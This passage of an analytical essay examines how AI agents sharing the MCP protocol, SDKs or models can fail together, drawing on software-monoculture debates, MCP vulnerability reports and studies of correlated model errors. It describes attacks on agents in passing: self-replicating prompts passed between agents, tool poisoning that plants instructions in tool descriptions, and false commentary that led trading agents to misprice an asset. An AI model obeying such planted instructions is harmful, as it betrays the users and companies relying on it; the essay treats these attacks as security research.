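Contagion, unlike a common-cause failure, requires a connection between the agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for agents within a single organization. It uses "monoculture collapse" for agents that share weaknesses because they run on similar models, and "cascading reliability failures" for errors that pass from agent to agent. Disconnecting the agents stops an error from spreading, but it doesn't help 1,000 agents that have each already installed the same faulty SDK.

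Whether a spreading failure dies out depends on how many other agents each failed agent brings down on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease its reproduction number, R. If R is below 1, each round of failures tends to be smaller than the last. The expected total, including the first failure, is then 1/(1 − R), which is two failures at 0.5, ten at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If R is above 1, the failure can grow until it runs out of vulnerable agents. At 1.5, the tenth round would bring about 58 new failures and the twentieth about 3,300. A modest increase in connections therefore matters most when R is near 1, where it can turn a minor incident into a very large one.

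For agents, the reproduction number is roughly the number of others that a compromised agent contacts before someone stops it, times the share of agents with the weakness, times the chance that the attack works on a vulnerable agent. Suppose a compromised agent contacts 20 others, and the attack works on a quarter of the vulnerable ones. If every agent has the weakness, the reproduction number is 5. If only 10% have it, the number is 0.5 and the attack dies out. The number reaches the threshold of 1 when 20% of agents have the weakness.

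Convergence can raise the first two factors. A common protocol lets a compromised agent contact more agents, and common software increases the share of agents with the same weakness. In early laboratory demonstrations, researchers wrote prompts that made one AI agent pass the same prompt on to others. Such prompts exploit the model reading them rather than the protocol.

Companies can also get below the threshold without making their agents more varied. If they stop a compromised agent after it has contacted three others instead of 20, the reproduction number falls from 5 to 0.75 even though every agent has the weakness. This works only if the attack spreads slowly enough for a person or an automatic limit to stop compromised agents in time.

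### The warning about software monoculture

Security experts have already had this debate about personal computers. In *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), seven of them argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered society. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, according to a market research firm they cited. Two worms, Nimda and Slammer, had recently attacked millions of Windows computers. Geer and colleagues argued that these worms spread so fast because the next machine they reached was very likely to run the same software.

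In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a published exchange with a critic, Geer explained that an attack turns a computer from a victim into an attacker, much as an infected person becomes infectious, and that it spreads most easily when all the computers are alike. Backup computers of the same kind don't help, because the attack can reach them too. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted diversity instead of more backups, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government.

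In the earlier example, a 50% cap would reduce the reproduction number from 5 to 2.5. An attack on one system could still spread, but only among the half of agents using that system. If agents contacted each other at random, it would eventually reach about 45% of all agents instead of 99%. Getting below the threshold would take at least six equally common systems. The main benefit of the cap would be to keep the other half of the agents working, which is valuable if they can take over essential work.

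The argument assumes that computers with the same operating system are similar enough for one attack to work on most of them, that a second system has different flaws, and that the attack moves faster than people repair their machines. The third assumption was easy to defend in 2003, since Slammer exploited a flaw for which a fix had been available for six months. The second is weaker. Nimda used five separate flaws in Microsoft's software, and an attacker could just as well combine a flaw in Windows with one in a rival system.

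The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the report, had opposed Microsoft in earlier antitrust disputes. It said the experts had reached their conclusions independently. Its opposition to Microsoft may help explain why the report discusses the disadvantages of a monopoly much more than those of variety, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Geer and colleagues objected to shared software, not shared protocols. They wanted to combine the 50% cap with common standards so that different systems could work together, and they wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces. Their argument is a reason to worry if everyone builds agents with the same SDK. It also favors an open protocol such as MCP, because companies can switch SDKs and still exchange messages.

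But a common standard can itself be flawed. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, a 2008 workshop report for the US Air Force, Birman and Schneider called standards "a form of monoculture". They warned that diversity couldn't defend against attacks that exploit a badly designed interface. So using several SDKs wouldn't protect agents from an unsafe specification.

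### The costs of variety

Bruce Schneier, one of the experts behind the 2003 report, later found three problems with the original argument, though he still considered monoculture dangerous (*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, 2010). The first is that computers with the same software differ more than genetically identical potatoes do, because they have different settings, firewalls and updates. A particularly virulent worm called Storm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, at most 1%. The market share of a piece of software can therefore greatly exaggerate how many of its users a single attack will reach.

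His second objection was that variety takes more money and expertise. A company with two operating systems has to learn how to secure both, and Schneier thought one system set up by experts was far safer than two set up by people who knew less. Dave Aucsmith, Geer's critic in *Monoculture*, compared this to an airline, which accepts a small risk that a design defect will ground its whole fleet because having many types of aircraft would cost more every day.

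Third, Schneier argued that two varieties are little better than one, pointing out that traditional South American potato farmers relied on hundreds. He added that a varied network can be less secure than a uniform one, because an attacker can target its weakest part.

Suppose each SDK independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious hole that an attacker knows about. If all of a company's agents use one SDK, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting into all of them. If half use one SDK and half use another, the attacker has a 19% chance of finding a hole in at least one SDK, but only a 1% chance of finding holes in both. Using two SDKs therefore cuts the risk of losing every agent from 10% to 1%, unless the agents trust each other. In that case, breaking into one half gives access to the other, and the risk rises to 19%.

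The Air Force asked for the 2007 workshop because it was about to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. Birman and Schneider concluded that whether this was wise depended on the type of attack:

| What the attack exploits | Effect of identical systems |
|---|---|
| A mistake in setting up a computer | Safer, because experts can prepare one setup carefully |
| A flaw in the software | More dangerous, because every computer has the flaw |
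| Trust between computers | Safer than a mixture, because a mixture offers more ways in |

They recommended that the Air Force go ahead, partly because they believed setup mistakes were the most common problem. But they had no data on how common each type of attack was. They also predicted that attackers would turn to software flaws once the setup mistakes were gone, so the choice that was safest at first might not stay that way.

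Birman and Schneider also saw that software can create some variety without separate development teams, by randomly rearranging how each copy of a program uses memory. An attack written for one copy then crashes another instead of taking it over. But a crash is still a failure, and at the time these methods didn't work for interpreted programming languages, which would include the Python used in one of MCP's SDKs.

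Splitting developers among many projects can also leave more flaws in each. Suppose 1,000 agents could either share one SDK that fails for everyone on one day in 500, or each use separate code that fails independently on one day in 100. The shared SDK causes an average of two failures a day instead of ten, so it is better if every failure does the same harm. But if the harm is the square of the number of failures that day, it averages 2,000 for the shared SDK and about 110 for the separate code. People can therefore disagree about whether to share the same software and both be right, if they have different kinds of harm in mind.

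### Sharing a judgment

Sharing an algorithm can lead to worse results even when it works as intended, without the breakdowns or attacks in the examples so far. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

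Suppose two restaurants are choosing among three cooks who are truly worth 10, 5 and 0. Each restaurant's own ranking puts the best cook first 57% of the time, and a shared ranking service does so 60% of the time. If the errors follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which rankings become less likely the further they are from the true order, each restaurant can expect a cook worth the following on average:

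| This restaurant uses | The other uses its own ranking | The other uses the service |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The service | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each restaurant does better with the service whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 6.19, but they would have got 6.21 if both had kept their own rankings. When both use the service, the second restaurant has to take the next cook on a list that may be wrong. With its own ranking, it might have noticed a good cook the service had ranked too low.

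The loss in this example is only about 0.2%. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also found cases in which the effect disappears. Under another standard ranking model, a shared algorithm does no harm, and each firm should use the most accurate ranking. With certain kinds of error and 15 candidates, a firm can even do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

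The harmful result requires the shared ranking to be only slightly better than the private ones, since a much better ranking makes up for the lost second opinion. It also requires the private rankings to be independent, which is doubtful because people and algorithms often rely on the same information and make the same mistakes. Raghavan raised this objection himself in a later paper with Brian Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026).

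Hedden and Raghavan concluded that monoculture in hiring is less harmful than its critics think. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers use the same algorithm. Critics often complain that a person rejected by a shared algorithm will have no chance anywhere, but someone whom every employer ranks second could also miss out if the employers have different favorites. Sharing an algorithm changes who is left out, and Hedden and Raghavan found no general reason to expect it to exclude disadvantaged groups more often.

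Hedden and Raghavan took the loss of information more seriously. Suppose a new supplier's first two deliveries happen to be late. If every restaurant's agent relies on the same ratings, they may all stop ordering, and nobody will discover that the supplier is usually punctual. If the restaurants kept separate ratings, some would probably have received their deliveries on time and kept ordering. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, in a simple model of this kind, separate groups are more likely to identify the better option in the long run. A shared service can reduce the problem by deliberately trying uncertain options, as many online platforms do.

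Hedden and Raghavan's main answer is to combine many judgments into one shared algorithm. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, firms that used the average of everyone's estimates hired the best people. Firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared a single ordinary estimate did worst. The average does well because independent errors tend to cancel out. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that this may be impractical, since somebody would have to collect all the separate judgments first.

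Competition may also limit the damage, because a firm can profit from finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm misses. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result showing that firms that freely choose their rankings achieve at least half the value of the best possible outcome. They call this loss modest, though the result allows it to be as large as half. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also bounds the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

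These results could apply to agents that use the same service to find suppliers. If 100 restaurants' agents all rank one fishmonger first, only the first few will get its salmon, and the rest will have to try others. Hiring is similar, since nobody can take two full-time jobs. But an attacker who uses a security flaw to break into one restaurant's agent can still break into the other 99. Hedden and Raghavan recognize that shared algorithms can exclude more people when the same person can be chosen repeatedly. Their example is film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. Their defense of monoculture is therefore stronger against Kleinberg and Raghavan's criticism than against Geer's.

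Combining judgments also works less well for protocols than for rankings, because agents can average several estimates of a supplier's quality but not two message formats. A company could have two independent SDKs process each message and stop if the results differ, though it would have to maintain both. That would catch many coding errors, but not an unsafe rule in the specification.

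## What have the flaws found so far shown?

Security researchers have spent two years examining MCP, and their work provides some evidence that agents with a common protocol often have common flaws. A common flaw can be exactly the same fault in many programs, or it can be a similar mistake made by many developers, which an attacker would have to exploit one program at a time. Most of the MCP flaws found so far are of the second kind.

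### Starting a local server

An MCP client starts a server on its own computer by running a command, like one a person would type to open a program. MCP's official SDKs run whatever command the application passes them. This is harmless if the application's developer wrote the command. But some applications let users supply it, and an outsider who gets access to that setting can run other programs on that computer.

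In April 2026 the security company OX Security, in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. It listed ten affected products, and only three had a patch.

The 200,000 servers in the title are an extrapolation. OX counted just over 7,000. *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, puts the count at 7,374 and says it came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The post calls these servers vulnerable, but OX's own summary makes the weaker claim that they are "publicly accessible". OX ran commands on six live platforms to demonstrate the flaw and didn't report any attacks by others. It sells software that detects the flaw, so it had a reason to prefer the largest number.

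OX had asked Anthropic to change the SDKs. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, its technical account, it suggested limiting applications to a list of approved commands, or at least making developers switch on an option marked as unsafe. Anthropic declined, replying that local servers are supposed to work this way, that the design is a secure default, and that developers are responsible for checking what users enter. LangChain and FastMCP, whose software passes such commands on to Anthropic's SDK, gave similar answers. According to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the main argument was that a protocol for every kind of application shouldn't restrict which programs developers can start.

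Anthropic is right that a function for starting programs has to start programs. Abderrahmane Smimite, who audited his own team's MCP server after reading the report, thinks OX's headline makes a narrow problem sound broad, because the danger arises only when untrusted input reaches the command. But the developers of ten products let that happen, so the default is evidently easy to misuse. Checking the input is also harder than Anthropic suggested in its reply. The developers of the agent-building tool Flowise knew about the risk and allowed only certain commands, and OX still got around their restrictions. Adding a warning to the SDK would have taken very little work.

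This is the closest MCP has come to a flaw in its basic design, yet no single attack would have worked on every product. OX had to study each of the six platforms separately because each had connected MCP in its own way. It also found five coding assistants vulnerable, but an attacker could exploit only Windsurf without any action by the user. On the public internet, OX found 915 copies of LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM. These were probably the most uniform targets, because they shared a whole application as well as a protocol.

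### Flaws in the official SDKs

Later experience with SDK updates suggests that OX was too optimistic when it argued that one change to the SDKs would instantly protect every project built on them.

In September 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP Python SDK disclosed that a malicious server could trick an application into handing over its credentials for another service. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) explains that the SDK didn't always check which login service it was dealing with. A kitchen agent that connected to a dishonest supplier's server could have exposed the credentials for the restaurant's accounting system.

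Versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 had the flaw, but many programs that used them were safe. The flaw didn't affect servers, clients that connect only to local servers, or clients that supply their own login tokens. In the earlier example, 12 of 20 agents used the Python SDK, so such an error could affect at most 12 of them.

The maintainers released the fix on September 7, but in applications that log in without a person present, it takes effect only after the developer updates and specifies which login service to expect. Version 1.30.0 produces a warning about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default.

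Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* had described essentially the same weakness months earlier. Anthropic confirmed that the analysis was accurate and closed the report as a duplicate, and the MCP project was publicly tracking the underlying issue as a gap in the specification. The SDK had also skipped a check that an existing OAuth standard required, so the flaw came partly from the specification and partly from the code.

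On October 20, the maintainers of the TypeScript SDK published five more advisories (public notices about security flaws). Updating alone fixes only two of the five (Cornelißen, 2026, *MCP-SDK*).

| Flaw | Is updating enough? |
|---|---|
| A reply meant for one client can go to another | No, developers have to change their code |
| A server accepts login tokens issued for a different service | No, developers have to turn on a check |
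| One request can use up the server's memory | No, developers have to set a limit |
| A client can send credentials to another website when redirected | Yes |
| Experimental tasks aren't tied to the session that created them | Yes |

The misdirected replies are the most serious problem. The SDK matches replies to requests by number, and every client starts counting at zero. If a server handles several clients through one shared object, a price meant for one restaurant can go to another. The official example code set up servers this way, so developers who followed it probably copied the flaw. The new version prevents servers from sharing the object between clients, so an affected server stops working until its developer rewrites part of it.

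OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes a very similar leak in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.26.0, but it turned up again in the 2.x versions. Packages built on the SDK inherited the original leak. Users of one such package, mcp-handler, had to update even though the fault was in the SDK, as GitLab explains in *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026).

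Different SDKs can also have the same flaw. A malicious website can sometimes use a visitor's browser to contact programs on the visitor's own computer. GitLab's database shows that three official SDKs left the protection against this off by default: TypeScript (GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025)), Python (*CVE-2025-66416* (2025)) and Go (*CVE-2026-34742* (2026)). The security company Mondoo lists a similar flaw in the Java SDK and notes that the specification already required servers to check where requests come from, so the fault lay in the four SDKs rather than in the specification. The Python SDK also had the same redirect problem as the TypeScript SDK, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*.

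Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* attributes many vulnerabilities to designs or behavior that several SDKs share. Maintainers who receive a report about one SDK are supposed to check the others and coordinate the fixes, so that publishing one advisory doesn't expose everyone else. For the browser problem, the TypeScript and Python advisories came out on the same day, but the Go advisory followed four months later.

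A company therefore gets less protection from using two official SDKs than it would if their flaws were independent. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 10% chance of knowing a serious hole in each SDK, and so a 1% chance of knowing one in both. If half of each SDK's holes also exist in the other, that 1% chance rises to about 5%, which is still half the risk of putting every agent on one SDK.

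### The same mistake by separate teams

Similar flaws in the official SDKs aren't very surprising, because their maintainers belong to one project and can borrow from each other. It would be more telling if unrelated organizations kept making the same mistake. In May 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin predicted that they would.

The mistake, called server-side request forgery, is that an MCP server contacts a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. Anyone who can influence the agent can then make the server contact a company's internal systems. Mohiuddin argued that the cause was structural, so teams with no code or owner in common should all produce the flaw.

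Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organizations had fixed the flaw by October: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Google's flaw had a severity score of 8.0 out of 10, while Mohiuddin rated JPMorgan's as medium.

JPMorgan's developers introduced the flaw themselves when they added a tool that fetched addresses supplied by the caller. The Amazon Web Services project they started from never did this. Another tool in the same server accepted only addresses on an approved list, so MCP didn't prevent them from fetching addresses safely.

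Mohiuddin's prediction came true, but it wasn't very risky. He chose which servers to examine and reported all five flaws himself, and web developers had been making this mistake since long before MCP. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) estimates that about 1% of the MCP servers in the official registry have this flaw. At that rate, checking 500 random servers would turn up about five. Five fixes would therefore be much more impressive if Mohiuddin had checked ten servers than if he had checked 1,000.

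The 1% doesn't settle the question either, because many servers never fetch addresses. If a tenth of servers fetch them, about one in ten of those has the flaw, but if only a fiftieth do, about one in two has it. A proper test would compare MCP servers that accept addresses with ordinary web services that do the same. If the MCP servers had the flaw much more often, that would be good evidence of a structural cause.

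MCP does make the flaw more dangerous in one respect. In ordinary software, a developer often decides in advance which addresses a program will contact. With MCP, the agent's model fills in the tool's inputs, and it may do so just after reading a web page or an email from an attacker. Outsiders therefore have another way to exploit a carelessly written server, even if MCP developers are no more careless than others.

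The five flaws also needed five separate fixes, and Google's fix didn't help JPMorgan. An attacker could use the same method to search for the flaw everywhere, but would still have to find the servers that had it and work out what each one could reach. A shared method therefore makes attacks easier without making all the servers fail at once.

### How common are the flaws?

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tried to measure how many servers are sound, which can't be learned from individual flaws. Kraishan collected all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August, obtained source code for 14,353 of them and scanned it for 31 suspicious patterns. In July, Padilla ran security tests on 414 live servers from his survey of the public internet.

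Kraishan's scanner flagged 15.2% of the servers, including 11.1% with at least one problem it rated as severe. Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand, and only 56% were real. The scanner did worst on command injection, in which a server runs commands hidden in a tool's input. Only seven of 42 such findings were real. After correcting for these errors, Kraishan estimated that about 7.6% of the servers scanned, or roughly 1,100, had severe problems. The scanner missed few problems in the files Kraishan checked, but it read at most 40 files per project, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

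The two studies produced very different numbers for some flaws:

| | Kraishan's census | Padilla's live audit |
|---|---|---|
| Servers tested | 14,353 | 414 |
| Method | Scanned source code | Tested running servers |
| Server-side request forgery | 1.0% after correction | 7.0% |
| Command injection | 0.2% after correction | 9.2% |
| Tool poisoning | None found | 11.4% |

Tool poisoning means planting misleading instructions in a tool's name or description for the model to follow. Kraishan looked for such instructions in the code, while Padilla's category also includes tools that change without notice during a session. The two also studied different servers. Padilla tested only those on the public internet, but the registry also lists many that run on the user's own computer.

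Padilla's percentages are probably too high. They come from automated tests whose accuracy he hadn't yet measured, and he warns that the figures may change. His most reliable result is the 68 vulnerabilities he verified by hand, including one that could have exposed the contents of a database. Both studies were also the work of a single researcher, so nobody else checked the judgments about which findings were real.

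Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers, or 92%, lacked OAuth, but some of those used another method, such as a fixed key, so they weren't all open to anyone. Even so, 106 of the 464 servers in one of his scans, or 23%, let people use tools without any credentials. Kraishan also found that exposure to the network without proper authentication was the most common problem, and estimated that 6.8% of the scanned servers had it.

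Both researchers blame defaults more than individual carelessness. Padilla argues that MCP was designed mainly for programs on one computer, where the operating system provides some protection, and that the simplest way to put a server online leaves it without authentication. Kraishan repeatedly found the same few unsafe settings and traced them to common templates and frameworks. The US National Security Agency, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), adds that the specification makes authorization optional, so a server can follow the protocol and still be open to everyone.

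This is better evidence of a common cause than Mohiuddin's five cases, because it comes from large groups of servers and the researchers identified a plausible mechanism. Padilla compares MCP's unsafe default to those of Elasticsearch and Redis, two popular data systems that also once accepted connections without a password, so the problem isn't unique to MCP. Most of the servers Kraishan scanned had no findings, which suggests that an unsafe default doesn't expose everyone.

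However, a scan for careless code can't detect an unsafe practice that all servers share because the specification requires it. The official registry has a gap of this kind. Kraishan examined 72,606 version records and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. So nobody can use the registry to notice that a tool called `check_inventory` has started doing something else.

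The registry records the address where a server accepts connections. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, about 4%, had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a client isn't notified of them and can't tell a routine move from a takeover. Screening is a more basic problem in other catalogues. OX submitted a malicious test entry to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

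The NSA found that MCP programs vary widely in how they interpret messages and respond to tasks, and it blames an "underspecified" design. These differences should limit the damage from a single attack. OX, for example, had to study each platform separately. But the differences can also create flaws. If a client relies on the server to check permissions, and the server relies on the client, neither will check them. The NSA gives no figures, and its main example is two agents that interpret the same travel request differently because of earlier messages. That has more to do with their models and stored context than with the protocol.

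### Has one flaw caused many failures?

None of these sources reports one flaw in MCP causing many real failures at once. OX, Padilla and Mohiuddin found flaws by testing for them. The NSA lists security problems from real deployments, some of which attackers may have exploited, but each involves a particular product or type of tool.

Two years without a mass failure is only weak evidence that MCP is safe from one. Even if the chance of a mass failure were 30% a year, there would be a 49% chance of getting through two years without one. MCP also had far fewer users in its first year, so we can learn little from that year about the risk now. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, since an agent keeps working after its credentials are stolen and many MCP systems keep poor logs.

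The nearest thing to a shared failure came through a package registry rather than a protocol. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a worm that hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, in June 2026 and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants. The worm didn't need a flaw in MCP, and Python developers use PyPI for all kinds of software, so agents using another protocol could have been just as exposed.

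Zorz also describes how easily a bad package could reach an agent. At the security company Corelight, an administrator's computer ran an MCP server that was supposed to stay at one version. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages, because the program that launched it kept fetching new ones. The MCP SDK was among the packages that changed. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of them could allow the same kind of change.

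Automatic downloads deliver security fixes quickly, but they can deliver a hijacked package just as fast. Corelight stopped the changes on five servers by locking every package to an exact version. When it did this to one server, 40 of the packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that mattered for security. A company that locks its packages this way is better protected against the next worm, but it won't get the next SDK fix until someone installs it.

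## Would agents fail together even without a common protocol?

Agents would probably still fail together fairly often without a common protocol, because they can run on the same model or depend on the same host. Their developers can also make the same mistake separately, as did the five organizations that each had to fix the same flaw in their own MCP servers. Researchers have measured several of these effects, but not alongside the effect of a shared protocol.

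### Separate programmers, same mistakes

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, since a majority will then rarely be wrong about the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions do fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

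The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in 1,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Several of the shared mistakes were in the geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of those angles. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

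Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Of those 48 versions, 27 never failed on the million further tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of these tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

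The AI versions' overlapping failures exceeded the prediction by a factor of about four, compared with ten for the students' versions, because of one very poor AI version. It failed 10,469 tests, and chance overlaps with it make up about three quarters of the predicted 115. Without it, the excess would again be more than tenfold, so the smaller factor doesn't show that the AI versions were more independent.

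Using different coding tools made little difference. When two versions both failed at least once, they failed exactly the same tests 65% of the time if they came from the same tool and 55% of the time if they came from different tools. The most common mistake was again in the geometry. The program had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

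Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three versions, but the worst group failed 419 times. Coding agents could therefore provide a cheap backup for an official MCP SDK by writing a second implementation, though both might get the hardest parts of the specification wrong in the same way.

Security mistakes can also recur across programs that do different jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine AI models. At least 62% were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same kinds of errors. If developers use such models to write servers for a rival to MCP, those servers could well have some of the same vulnerabilities as today's MCP servers.

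### Models that make the same errors

An agent can also fail because its model makes a bad decision, even if all its code is correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

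Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, because a tempting wrong answer would attract people too. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more often, which can't be due to the questions alone. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so researchers have to correct for this when they compare them. A simple measure of similarity is (c − e)/(1 − e), where c is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure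 to include which wrong answers the models favor and how strongly. They applied it to 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose, even between models from different developers. They also found that harder questions explained little of the trend, and they left its cause open.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

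Averaging the judgments of n models with an average correlation of r reduces random error only as much as averaging those of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent models would. By this measure, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Leading models from different companies were no less correlated than three Gemini models, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40 respectively.

Hossain and colleagues found much more independence when they paired a leading model with a smaller open-weight one, which anyone can download, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the smaller models gave wrong answers about a third of the time. A panel of six leading and five smaller models answered 91.5% of the questions correctly by majority vote, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

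A lower correlation can also do surprisingly little to prevent joint errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two open-weight models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36, will both be wrong 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from reducing correlation when they used a simple classifier to read each model's internal state. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint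 errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, joint errors rose slightly.

Comparing models in pairs can also miss the worst cases, where every model is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. With so few questions, the exact figure is uncertain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

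Systems without language models can also fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a system that combined three different kinds of learning algorithm, none of them a language model. Its parts were still wrong together 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. So replacing a model may not be enough to prevent shared failures if the replacement learned from the same data.

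### Agents that make the same choices

These tests mostly use questions that have a correct answer. In a market, agents can also cause trouble by all making the same reasonable choice.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 AI models to do simple tasks such as naming a city. Some were rewarded for giving the same answer as another player, and others for giving a different one. When the reward was for matching, two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When the reward was for differing, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

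The models could behave differently from each other when rewarded for it, but they were much worse at it than people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies of one model, and models also matched less often if they first listed many answers and then chose one at random. A developer could probably reduce matching further by giving each agent a real random-number generator.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 agents asked for the same company. This clustering was clearest among GPT agents, but Claude and Gemini agents also chose that company most often. Some companies were both cheap and reliable, so the agents weren't necessarily making a mistake. A simple scoring formula also sent many shippers to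 the same company.

The market's rules affected how much of this concentration lasted. Each trucking company had limited capacity, so most of the agents had to use their second or third choice. The popular company's price then rose, and some agents tried cheap newcomers that had no ratings yet. With GPT and Gemini, concentration also rose steeply once each agent could see more than about ten companies, while with Claude it hardly changed as the list grew.

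Ezaki and colleagues then tried several remedies. Showing each company's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains. Neither using models from all three providers nor shuffling the list had a clear effect. For restaurants' agents, this suggests that a supplier's tool should report how much salmon is left as well as its price. MCP already allows a tool to return this, but doesn't require it.

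Shared choices can also help. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), AI agents traded a simulated asset whose true value the researchers controlled. The price stayed closer to that value when more of the traders were AI agents. But when every agent read the same commentary containing a false claim that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it appeared, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market without AI agents.

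This was a harsh test, because the false commentary was unanimous and included instructions to trade on it. Each simulated market used only one family of models, so the results don't show whether a mixture would have been safer. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Seven models are too few to settle the question, but the result agrees with the studies of wrong answers.

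### Shared hosts

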